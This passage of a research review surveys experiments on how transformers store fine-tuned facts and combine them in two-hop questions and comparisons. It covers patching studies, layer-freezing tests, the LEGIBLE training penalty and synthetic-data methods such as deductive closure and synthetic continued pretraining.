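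The decline came from the second lookup. The networks still recalled all the held-out single facts, so forgetting does not explain it, and the first pass still found the right bridge entity for most questions. Zhang and Chen do not know why predicting a relation damages the second lookup, and changing weight decay or the learning rate did not reliably prevent the decline. Networks that used another common way of encoding word positions also lost some accuracy when trained on answers only.

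They could not reproduce DiscoLoop's success either. In 32 runs, it never chained held-out facts, because the second pass copied the answer that the first pass had memorised. When they stopped DiscoLoop from feeding that answer back, it scored 97% and 100% in two runs on Fu and colleagues' original format. Fu and colleagues do not report their network's size or some of its training settings, and differences in these may explain the disagreement.

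### Architecture, exposure or objective

The most consistent finding is that learning a fact does not make it available at every stage of the network's calculation. An ordinary transformer that has learned Michelle's birth year from a single statement can retrieve it when the question names her, but usually not when it first has to work out that the question is about her. This failure depends on both the training data and the architecture. Venuto and Venuto fixed it by giving an ordinary transformer the right exposure to each fact, while Kohli and colleagues used a looped transformer, which can often do without that exposure.

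Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that exposure to two-hop contexts is necessary is therefore too broad. It holds for ordinary transformers when each fact appears only in its usual form. Their interventions changed which two-hop statements the model saw, but never presented the held-out facts in a form suited to the second step.

The same account may explain why Llama could name the creator of a fictional person's favourite language. Only the first step needed the invented fact, and the natural fact had probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including as the second step of a chain. This resembles the combination that Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network could handle. The account would also explain why released models do fairly well on natural facts. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions directly from memory.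 A useful test would reverse Balesni and colleagues' arrangement by putting a natural fact first and an invented one second. If the account is right, a model should do much worse.

The training objective is a separate problem, with less evidence behind it. The only evidence is one study of small networks that used a single sentence format. The objective still matters because real language models train on every token, so a looped network that chains facts well when trained to predict only the answers might not keep that ability in ordinary pretraining.

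Comparisons should avoid the obstacle in the second step, because the question names both entities. The closest evidence here is that an ordinary network scored over 80% when it used a held-out fact in the first step and a familiar one in the second. None of these experiments included comparisons, so they do not show whether training on every token would also weaken a network's ability to compare held-out entities.

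## Where fine-tuned facts are stored and whether later layers read them

A small transformer can store two facts and still fail to combine them, because a fact is not always available at the layers where it would be used. Researchers have looked for the same problem in released models by changing the internal states or weights of a fine-tuned model and checking whether its answers change. Their results consistently indicate that the model has stored the new facts, but differ on what prevents it from using them. Most of this work tests two-hop questions, so its relevance to comparisons is largely inferred.

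### Moving an internal state

Patching means copying an internal state from one run, layer or position of a network to another and letting the network continue from there. Wang and colleagues used one form of patching, causal tracing, on small transformers to test whether moving a state makes a correct answer wrong. Patching can also test whether moving a state corrects a wrong answer.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues use this second kind. For example, they teach a model that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then ask which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. IGFBP3 is the bridge entity, and the model often gets such questions wrong. If the model has 28 layers, one test might go as follows:

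1. Run the question and save the state at the word "embryo" after layer 21.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the state at "embryo" after layer 14 with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

If the model now answers mecasermin, the state at layer 21 contained the information it needed, and the layers after 14 could use that information once it was inserted at layer 14. The researchers call this self-patching because both states come from the same model and the same question. They repeat the test for every pair of layers.

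### Facts stored off the path used for reasoning

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. They checked that the models knew at most about 6% of these facts beforehand. The table gives the biomedical results for four of the models, before and after moving the state of the entity named in the question.

| Model | Recall | Two-hop questions, before | Two-hop questions, after | Shared-attribute questions, before | Shared-attribute questions, after |
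|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 92.1% |

Across all six models and both databases, moving a state raised two-hop accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning stores a new fact wherever it most easily produces the trained answer, often in very early or very late layers. They think the model chains facts in its middle layers, so that calculation misses the stored fact.

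Most of the helpful moves fit this picture because they put a state into a middle layer. However, the states came from early layers as well as late ones, and an early state that skips several layers can also correct the answer, so late retrieval of the fact does not fully explain the errors.

These accuracies are upper bounds. They use the most effective layers, which the researchers can identify only by knowing the right answer, and trying many pairs of layers gives a wrong answer many chances to become right. To measure part of this effect, the researchers inserted a state from an unrelated fact, which raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.4% to 19.4%. The state from the right fact raised it to 50.4%, so most of the gain depended on the content of the state. Still, about half or more of the questions remained wrong in nearly every case, which suggests that a fact's location is probably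 not the only obstacle.

The researchers also followed individual facts through training. Before the model had learned a fact, moving states did not help. Once it had, some moves worked, and more did with further training. This continued until the model could answer without any intervention in the successful cases, but stopped too early in the others. The researchers attribute this to the training signal, which almost disappears once the model can state the fact, so nothing pushes the fact into the layers where reasoning would need it.

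The questions in this study that come closest to comparisons ask about a shared attribute, such as which protein is a carrier for both of two drugs. These questions name both entities, so the model can look them up in parallel. The models did well on them without help, but this is weak evidence that they combined facts. Both drugs have the same carrier, so a model could answer correctly by recalling the fact about either one. Recalling one city's temperature isn't enough to compare two cities, because neither temperature is the answer.

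### Which layers hold a new fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, describe three groups of components that must work together for a model to use a new fact. Informative components store the fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the question and send the right query to the informative components. Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into an answer. If a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is asked which language people in his city speak, the upstream components supply "John Doe", the informative components return "Tokyo", and the downstream components map "Tokyo" to "Japanese".

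To find out which layers store the fact, they fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a released model with 32 layers, while keeping some layers fixed. The new fact was the first step in one set of questions, as with John Doe's language, and the second step in the other. In an example of the second kind, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible ones, where 0 means the model always put it first.

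| Layers kept fixed | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model still recalled the facts perfectly with either the early or the late layers fixed, so it could store a fact in either group. In a chain of reasoning, it could use a new fact as the first step if the fact was stored early, and as the second step if it was stored late.

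The result for second steps is surprising because the small transformers almost never applied a held-out fact to an entity they had to work out themselves. OLMo was worse at using new facts as second steps than as first steps, but still far better than chance. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so it may leave a usable copy of the fact in the later ones. Rank is also a more lenient measure than accuracy, and Feng and colleagues found that the ability appeared only at certain learning rates.

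Patching is a flawed way to find where a model adds new information, because replacing a state also overwrites everything earlier layers put into it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this by swapping weights instead of states. They run the original model but use the fine-tuned weights only at selected tokens. They taught four models about invented films, then asked for an actor's co-star. Using the fine-tuned weights only at that actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none of it.

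Nief and colleagues found that a model can recall a new fact in two ways. It can attach the fact to the name while reading the name, or retrieve the fact at the last token, just before answering. Either was sometimes enough on its own. If this also holds for other kinds of fact, only the first seems likely to help with comparisons, because a value retrieved in the final layers comes too late for the model to compare it. But the experiment tested only the recall of single facts.

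### Writing a fact as the model reads it

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the problem to the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to produce a word, such as "Japan" after a question about someone's citizenship. To name the head of state of that person's country, the model needs an internal state like the one it has after reading "Japan" in a sentence, and on Shi's account fine-tuning doesn't store the fact in that form. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar mismatch between producing a bridge entity's name and reading it.

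Shi tested this on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions for models with edited knowledge. Each edit changes one real-world fact, and 213 of the questions use the changed fact as their first step. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B stated the new facts almost perfectly. But at the words that refer to the bridge entity ("the country she is a citizen of"), its state at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit.

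Patching then showed that the second step still worked. Shi replaced the state at those words with the state the original model had after reading the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the editing method. When the patched state came from the old entity or an unrelated one instead, accuracy never exceeded 20%.

The method that Shi proposes, LEGIBLE, trains the model towards this state directly. Let h be the fine-tuned model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Anna", and let e be the original model's state after reading "Japan", both at the layer where the second step finishes reading the bridge entity. LEGIBLE adds the penalty

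‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

to the ordinary training loss. A second penalty keeps the states for three other people where they were, so that changing one person's country does not change everyone's. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

The table compares LEGIBLE with other methods on the 213 questions. CaKE trains on practice questions that another language model writes for each edit. Self-distillation uses questions that the edited model writes and answers with the new fact in its prompt. LRSD, Dai and colleagues' remedy, pulls an entity's state in the middle of the network towards its state in a later layer.

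| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |

LEGIBLE was roughly twice as accurate as the other methods in the table, and the edited models chained their new facts more often than the unedited models chained the original ones. LEGIBLE also did better on a 14-billion-weight model, scoring 78% compared with 42% for CaKE. On Balesni and colleagues' benchmark of fictional people linked to real things, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model could have scored at most about 67%, its accuracy when the question named the real thing.

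The strongest competing method was AlphaEdit, which changes early layers at the name of the fact's subject. It scored between 46% and 53% on the 213 questions. It also preserved nearly all of the model's other knowledge, whereas with LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a third of its facts about the same attribute of other subjects. AlphaEdit got at most 12% right when the new fact was needed for the second step. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that facts stored in early layers support only first steps.

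Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81% to 89% on MQuAKE questions whose final answer was the newly taught word. These scores are a poor guide to chaining because Shi trained a separate copy of the model on each edit, and a model just trained many times on one answer may give it to any similar question. Fine-tuned models often made this mistake on the 213 questions, where 25% to 56% of the errors from ordinary fine-tuning and CaKE were answers that named the bridge entity itself.

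A further experiment supports the distinction between saying and reading. Shi changed only the state that LEGIBLE trained towards. Training towards the vector that makes the model say "Japan" gave 22% to 23%, and training towards the vector for "Japan" as an input word gave 25% to 27%. But a state from just before the model copied the name also worked, at 49% to 67%, because it still carried the model's reading of the entity. Training seems to work when the target state resembles the entity as read, even if that state also predicts the word.

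The two diagnoses are compatible. Dai and colleagues moved states at the entity named in the question, and their success shows that a usable form of the fact exists somewhere in the network. Shi found that this usable form does not reach the bridge entity. The test results for LRSD are harder to reconcile. In its original tests, LRSD nearly doubled two-hop accuracy for two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth for two Llama models. In Shi's tests, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning and damaged much of the models' other knowledge. The two studies used different facts and trained on them differently, and neither isolates why the results differ.

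LEGIBLE also depends on the original model having a useful reading of the bridge entity. The model has one for Japan, but probably not for an invented city, so the method may not help when both facts are new.

### Whether the steps follow the order of the layers

Both diagnoses assume that a model resolves the first step in earlier layers than the second. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question this in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They studied GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE questions with two to four steps that the models answered correctly. To see what a state contained, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a separate prompt that makes the model describe it in words. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain appeared.

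In four-step questions, the final answer appeared at the last token of the question after about 4 layers of Llama 3, on average. The first bridge entity appeared at the name of the starting entity only after about 6 layers. At the last token, the entities appeared in the reverse order of the chain, with the third bridge entity following the final answer at about layer 6, the second at 13 and the first at 19.

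Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the question. In their account, words such as "head of state" and "capital" make some answers more likely before the model has identified a particular country, an early signal they compare to intuition. Deeper attention layers then select from these candidates.

This evidence against the accounts of two-hop failure has limits. Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-step questions, where Llama 3's bridge entity appeared at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10. An entity that appears in a state may also have little effect on the answer. Disturbing the early states at the last token affected Llama 3 much less than disturbing those at the starting entity, though in GPT-J the effect was stronger. All their facts also came from pretraining, and the wording of a question about such a fact can hint at the answer, whereas invented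 facts learned in fine-tuning offer few such hints.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives another reason to be careful about saying that a fact sits in a particular layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. With "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only a few layers process Merkel's name and gave the layers in between the states for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the layers in between were unnecessary. For most facts, the model needed several non-adjacent layers, and a second, deeper set could be used instead. "Early" and "late" storage are therefore better understood as the regions where changes have the most effect than as the exact locations of facts.

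### Learning the use before or after the fact

Where a model stores a fact matters only if other components have learned to read it from there. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to do this when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. It can then reduce its error by retrieving the stored fact instead of memorising the consequence separately. If the consequence comes first in training, the model has no stored fact to retrieve.

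They tested this with invented words. Each city was paired with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on the "dax" sentences (the facts) and the "wug" sentences (the consequences) in different orders, then taught them "dax" facts about new people and asked which animal went with each person. Models that had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, did much better than models that had seen the consequences first, although all of them had learned the original training data.

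They also transferred the skill to a model that had learned different "dax" facts, by adding the change in weights from training another model on the consequences. The average rank of the animal implied by the different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the change in weights came from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts, the average rank was 8.38. So the second stage of training had taught the model a step from city to animal that worked for other people.

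Feng and colleagues' experiment weakens the case that Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models compared majors so badly only because they learned all the biographies first. In that experiment, teaching the facts first did not cause such harm. The parallel is loose, because Feng and colleagues' models already had broad pretraining and each consequence followed from one fact. The result also suggests that teaching comparisons before any of the facts would be the worst order.

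### Why training would favour generalisation at all

A network can fit its training data without giving sensible answers about held-out entities, so some property of training must favour solutions that generalise. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, attribute this bias to how a transformer's weights are arranged.

They first fine-tuned five released models on facts about fictional people, such as that Raul lives in Paris. For a fifth of the people, the training data also stated a consequence, such as that the person speaks French. The models inferred the consequence for the other people almost perfectly. They also extended arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, although less reliably. A model can therefore learn a false rule in the same way as a true one, which is why the paper's title mentions hallucination. The evidence varies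 by pairing. When professions were paired with favourite colours, the right colour had an average rank between 0.82 and 1.84, where 0 is the top rank, and guessing at random among the five colours would give an average of 2.

The theory concerns a one-layer transformer. Its attention layer uses one matrix, V, to take information from a token and another, O, to turn it into an output. Only their product affects the answer, so theorists often replace the pair with a single matrix. The two versions can represent the same answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, with 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and consequences, both versions fitted the training data, but only the one with two matrices generalised.

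A small example shows the reason. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris. Let the three trained links have strength 1, and let x be the strength of the untrained link from Raul to French:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

With a single matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The sum is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul's language. With two matrices, training favours a small sum of squares in each, which amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of their product. This norm has the same formula as in the reversal curse example of Alice and Bob, and it is again smallest at x = 1. Raul then has the same row as Alice, which makes the table simpler, so the network infers that he speaks French.

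For the full task, Huang and colleagues prove that the right consequence for a held-out person scores higher than every alternative by at least √(m₁/m₂) or 1, whichever is smaller, where m₁ is the number of people per city whose language the training data states and m₂ is the number whose language it leaves out. With one person stated and three left out, the margin is at least about 0.58, compared with at least 1 for the trained answers. The bound depends only on the ratio of m₁ to m₂, which fits the finding that a handful of examples was enough for the released models.

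The argument explains how a held-out entity can inherit an answer from trained entities that share its value. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, where the model successfully gave the luckiness score of a held-out person's major. The argument doesn't cover comparisons, because their answers depend on two values. It also wouldn't apply to temperatures if every city had a different one, because no trained city would share the held-out city's value.

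Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain why chaining is demanding. In their model, each entity's vector contains all of its attributes side by side, and a small feed-forward network selects the one needed to answer the question. When the researchers trained such a transformer, froze the selecting network and replaced the vectors to encode entirely new facts, the transformer retrieved those facts without further training, so the selection rule did not depend on particular entities.

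With R relations, each entity's vector needs room for R attributes. To answer a k-step question without writing out the steps, a network must either store the answers to every possible chain in the vector, about R^k of them, or keep a large table of facts in its other weights. For 20 relations and two steps, the vector would have to hold 400 answers per entity instead of 20. Written reasoning removes the need for this extra storage because the network retrieves the fact for each step separately. Ravfogel and colleagues do not analyse comparisons, but the same argument suggests that these should need little extra storage. Each city's vector already contains its temperature, so the network has to select two values and subtract.

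An informal conjecture posted on an online forum proposes a similar limit. Under this conjecture, a transformer can learn to answer a problem directly if a fairly small set of rules solves it in a fixed number of steps, with arithmetic counting as one step. Comparison meets this condition because it takes two lookups and a subtraction, but chains of unlimited length do not. Its author has since corrected part of the supporting evidence, because some algebraic tasks that had seemed impossible to learn turned out to be learnable when the network had a comparable amount of training data.

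### How models encode and compare numerical attributes

None of these explanations has been tested on comparisons in a fine-tuned model. The evidence for off-path storage comes from two-hop and shared-attribute questions, and the evidence for LEGIBLE, extractive structures and layer-order inversion comes from chains of facts. Wang and colleagues traced comparisons inside a network, but only a small one trained from scratch. For released models, the closest evidence concerns numerical attributes learned in pretraining.

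Models appear to represent numeric attributes, such as a person's birth year, along a few directions in their internal states. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) identifies such directions and shows that pushing the state one way along them makes the model give a later year, while pushing it the other way makes it give an earlier one. The model therefore uses these directions when it states the value.

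*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) extends this to comparisons of birth years, death years and latitudes. It identifies a small set of directions that predict each attribute. Altering the states along these directions changed the models' yes-or-no answers to comparisons, which is direct evidence that released models can use an internal representation of the value when they compare two entities.

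Later layers do not reliably use the stored facts in comparisons. The 5,000 test pairs included only entities whose values the model could state when asked, yet its accuracy in comparing them was around 75% for years and 56% for latitudes. If the model guessed at random whenever it failed to use both values, it used both in about half of the year pairs and an eighth of the latitude pairs.

Part of the difficulty may arise after retrieval. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gave models with 7 to 8 billion weights two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and asked which was larger. A linear classifier could read the numbers' sizes, and which was larger, from the models' internal states, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. They did not have to recall either number, so the failure lay between the internal comparison and the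 answer. Most models answered more accurately after training that made their internal representations encode the comparison better.

Attributes can also interfere with each other. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the directions for related attributes overlap, so the internal representation of a city's population also helps to predict its area. A shared representation of size may let a model use one comparison procedure for several attributes, but it could also lead the model to say that the more populous of two cities has the larger area even when it doesn't.

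Failing to find a number in a model's internal state is only weak evidence that the number is absent. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models encode numbers as combinations of waves. A probe designed for that pattern recovered pieces of long numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while a general-purpose tool that translates internal states into words missed much of what they contained.

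These methods could show whether fine-tuned attribute facts fail in the same way as two-hop facts. Suppose a model has learned the distances of two restaurants but compares them wrongly. If the distances appear too late for the layers that compare them, moving each restaurant's state from a late layer to a middle one should correct the answer. If the distances are in a form those layers can't use, moving the states may do little, but shifting them along the direction that represents distance should work. If neither helps, the model has probably not learned to compare the values. Mehri and Schütze's results suggest a simpler first check of whether a linear classifier can read the distance from the model's state at the restaurant's name.

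## Changing how the facts are presented in training or in the prompt

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and change how the facts are presented. They have put facts in the prompt, surrounded them with stories, and trained models on conclusions that follow from them. Most of these methods improve accuracy on questions that combine facts, sometimes by a lot.

When text is added to the training data, a gain shows transfer only if the tested entities are still held out. Suppose someone adds "Lisbon is warmer than London" because it follows from the two temperatures. This widens the training data's coverage, but Lisbon and London are no longer held out, so a model that then chooses Lisbon as the warmer city may only be repeating the added sentence.

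### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing invented facts or put the same documents in its prompt. They then checked which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

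One test used the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' work on the reversal curse. The model had to match a description to one of four names. It was almost always right with the 3,600 training examples in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on them its accuracy was close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. This was because it always favoured names it had been trained to produce after a description, and the correct names had only appeared before their descriptions.

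Another test used 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The training data stated every comparison outright, so the model never had to look up two values. Putting the comparisons in the prompt had a smaller advantage over training here, possibly because nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. Accuracy with the prompt also fell substantially on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

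The researchers also tested simple inferences. The training examples stated, for instance, that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but putting the facts in the prompt worked much better. A smaller version of the model sometimes did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the advantage of putting them there depends on the model.

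The largest dataset described 110 categories that had the structure of real animals and objects but nonsense names. The facts supported one another, and the model got some reversals right after fine-tuning alone. The test closest to held-out entities used categories for which training gave only the parent category. The model had to infer everything else, as someone might infer that an unfamiliar kind of bird has wings. It had difficulty with these questions even with the documents in its prompt. This suggests that retrieval from the weights was not the only obstacle, but the evidence is weak because, for the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents and may have left out the one fact about a held-out category.

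*Latent learning* (2025) compares these results with research on animal memory. It suggests that information learned gradually, through changes to weights, may stay tied to the task or format in which it was learned. Remembering particular experiences would allow more flexible use of the information, much as putting it in the prompt does.

### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to work with information in its prompt to improve its training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole training set with one document singled out, and asked for everything that followed from that document. Fine-tuning on the original and generated text together brought accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts close to the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. It also improved the other results,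 and on the largest dataset it often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt.

This gain comes mostly from the added text covering more of what is tested. The instructions for generating that text include an example that turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", the same form that the comparison test uses. The model that wrote the inferences had to use the facts flexibly, but the fine-tuned model may only have had to recall those inferences. Questions about held-out categories remained difficult even with the added text.

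Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had already trained models on the logical consequences of facts. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes statements that follow from a starting fact and statements that contradict it.
2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method selects the most probable set of judgements that is logically consistent.
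3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements in that set that it judged true.

With Llama 2 7B, the method raised accuracy by 3% to 26% on three benchmarks when the starting facts came from a trusted source. In one example, the model starts from the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. It adds that the steam train was invented there and concludes that both come from the same country. That conclusion compares the two entities, so neither would still count as held out. Training on every consequence also takes a lot of compute as entities are added, because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of entities.

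In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items with five questions about each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Larger Qwen2.5 models answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Training on paraphrases helped little. Training on questions and answers that the model had written about each item helped most, and in mathematics and coding it brought the larger models close to their accuracy with the news in the prompt.

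The benefit almost disappeared when each of these training examples began with the news item. The answer is then easy to predict, so training changes the weights very little. Lampinen and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. Their generated text was more useful when they split it into separate sentences, perhaps because a restatement is easy to predict from the sentence before it.

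Park and colleagues generated questions about the same news items they tested, so their method is another example of wider training coverage. In mathematics, though, a test question could use numbers that no generated question had used, so some of the improvement may come from applying a learned rule to new inputs.

### Expanding a small set of documents

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied the idea to 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document and then write about how pairs and triples of them were related. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting 455 million tokens.

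The added training raised the model's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model reached 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt, so the gain from training was about 80% as large as the gain from search. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse, and training on repeated paraphrases gave much smaller gains.

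Yang and colleagues explain the improvement with a mathematical model in which a network knows only the relations it has trained on. The documents state a random share p of all possible relations between entities. At each step, the method picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations connects them, it adds the relation between the two to the training data, along with others along the chain. After t steps, the share of relations the network knows is roughly

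p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here C depends on how many pairs a chain can connect, μ(k) is the share of those pairs in group k, and a_k is the chance that one step covers a given pair in that group. The curve rises quickly and then levels off, because rewriting the documents can't add a relation that doesn't follow from them.

The formula closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, so the gains are consistent with memorising more relations without any transfer. The fit doesn't prove this, since a sum of this kind can match many curves that rise and level off.

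In one example, the model went beyond the generated relations by comparing the journalist David Plotz's commentary on American dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*. The two commentaries came from separate articles, which the generated text never connected, so the pair was new, although each article had already appeared in many composed forms. This was a single free-form answer, and Yang and colleagues call the example artificial.

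### Stories and questions that need the new fact

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should learn a fact by using it. For example, to teach a model that Robert Sterling is the new chief executive of McDonald's, they have Gemini 3 write a news story about the appointment. The model then writes questions that depend on the story, such as "What is the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads?" A copy of the model answers them with the story in its prompt. The researchers train the original model, usually without the story in its prompt, to match the copy's output probabilities.

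The control uses the same method and stories, but its questions ask for the new fact directly. None of its training questions requires combining the new fact with another one, so it tests transfer. The full method adds about 25 to 55 multi-step questions per fact. The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores when it answers directly.

| Test questions | Trained on direct questions | Trained on multi-step questions |
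|---|---|---|
| Realistic changes, such as a new chief executive | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Realistic changes, needing two or three new facts | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Changes that contradict known facts | 36.0% | 89.0% |
| Comparisons involving such changes | 70.4% | 86.9% |

The model trained on direct questions did surprisingly well on realistic changes. One test question asks for the head of government of a historical figure's country, so the model has to identify the country and then retrieve the new name. The task is probably easier because the answer is a name the model has practised producing. The model did much worse on changes that contradict known facts, where wider coverage accounts for most of the full method's score.

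The comparison results are the most relevant here. A score of 70.4% suggests that the model could use many facts it had seen only in direct questions, though it is hard to say how far this is above chance. Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions scored only 31.1%, perhaps because the model often used the original facts and so chose the wrong answer. The full method's generated questions combined one new fact with general knowledge and were not designed as comparisons, so its higher score may include some transfer from one type of composed question to another.

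Questions that need two or three new facts resemble a test on held-out pairs. The full method's training presented each fact in composed forms, but its generated questions focused on one new fact at a time. With written reasoning, accuracy on the multi-fact questions rose from 71.9% to 99.0%. There were only 32 such questions, so 71.9% means 23 correct answers.

Replacing the stories with bare statements of the facts lowered both recall and the ability to combine facts. This may be because the copy, in its written reasoning, often treated a bare statement as something the user wanted it to accept, even if the statement conflicted with reality. A model trained to imitate this reasoning may learn to accept the fact for one question without changing what it otherwise believes.

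### Facts that a model recalls and then rejects

Writing out its reasoning before answering sometimes made the model much less accurate. When the new facts contradicted known ones, the model trained on multi-step questions fell from 89.0% to 43.6% accuracy. Its accuracy when asked for the new facts alone also fell, from 98.6% to 72.3%.

In one case, the model had learned that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir, was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, an Indian film director. It recalled this correctly in its reasoning, then labelled the information "fictional" and answered from its earlier knowledge. Gao and colleagues attribute such errors to the new facts being implausible, because a model that writes a fact down can detect that it conflicts with what it learned earlier.

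These scores come from training on final answers only. When the researchers also trained the model on the copy's reasoning, its accuracy with written reasoning was 83.0%, but this lowered accuracy on questions needing several realistic new facts from 99.0% to 58.3%. The model sometimes repeated steps from its training examples that were irrelevant to the question. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on final answers, lost much less accuracy on the contradictory facts, falling from 84.8% to 78.3%.

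This makes it harder to use written reasoning to measure what a model could do with its stored facts. If the facts are implausible, a low score may mean that the model rejected them. The risk should be smaller for invented restaurants, since the model has no earlier belief about their distances.

### Training a model to reason with other facts

Another approach is to train a general skill and leave the tested facts out of the added data. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, generated questions about fictional people and families, such as who is the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend. They then trained models on these questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

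Training on 10,000 such questions raised Qwen3-0.6B's scores on real-world benchmarks, one of which includes comparisons, by 56% to 131% in relative terms. The models also improved on fictional worlds that were not in the training data and on questions with more steps than the training questions had. Fine-tuning on worked solutions improved performance on the fictional task but not on real-world questions.

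These gains transferred to new entities. But every prompt contained the facts needed for the answer, and the models wrote out their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became better at combining facts in their weights.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* does test stored facts. It gives the model a small component that can write a short thought after every few tokens of the question. In a two-hop question, the thought could be the name of the bridge entity. A second component turns the thought into vectors, which the model adds to the tokens that follow. The researchers supply the correct thoughts during training. The table gives the two-hop accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

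| Method | Facts in the fine-tuning data | Facts known from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Coconut, which feeds back vectors without putting them into words | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Thinking states | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Written reasoning | 54.8% | 43.1% |

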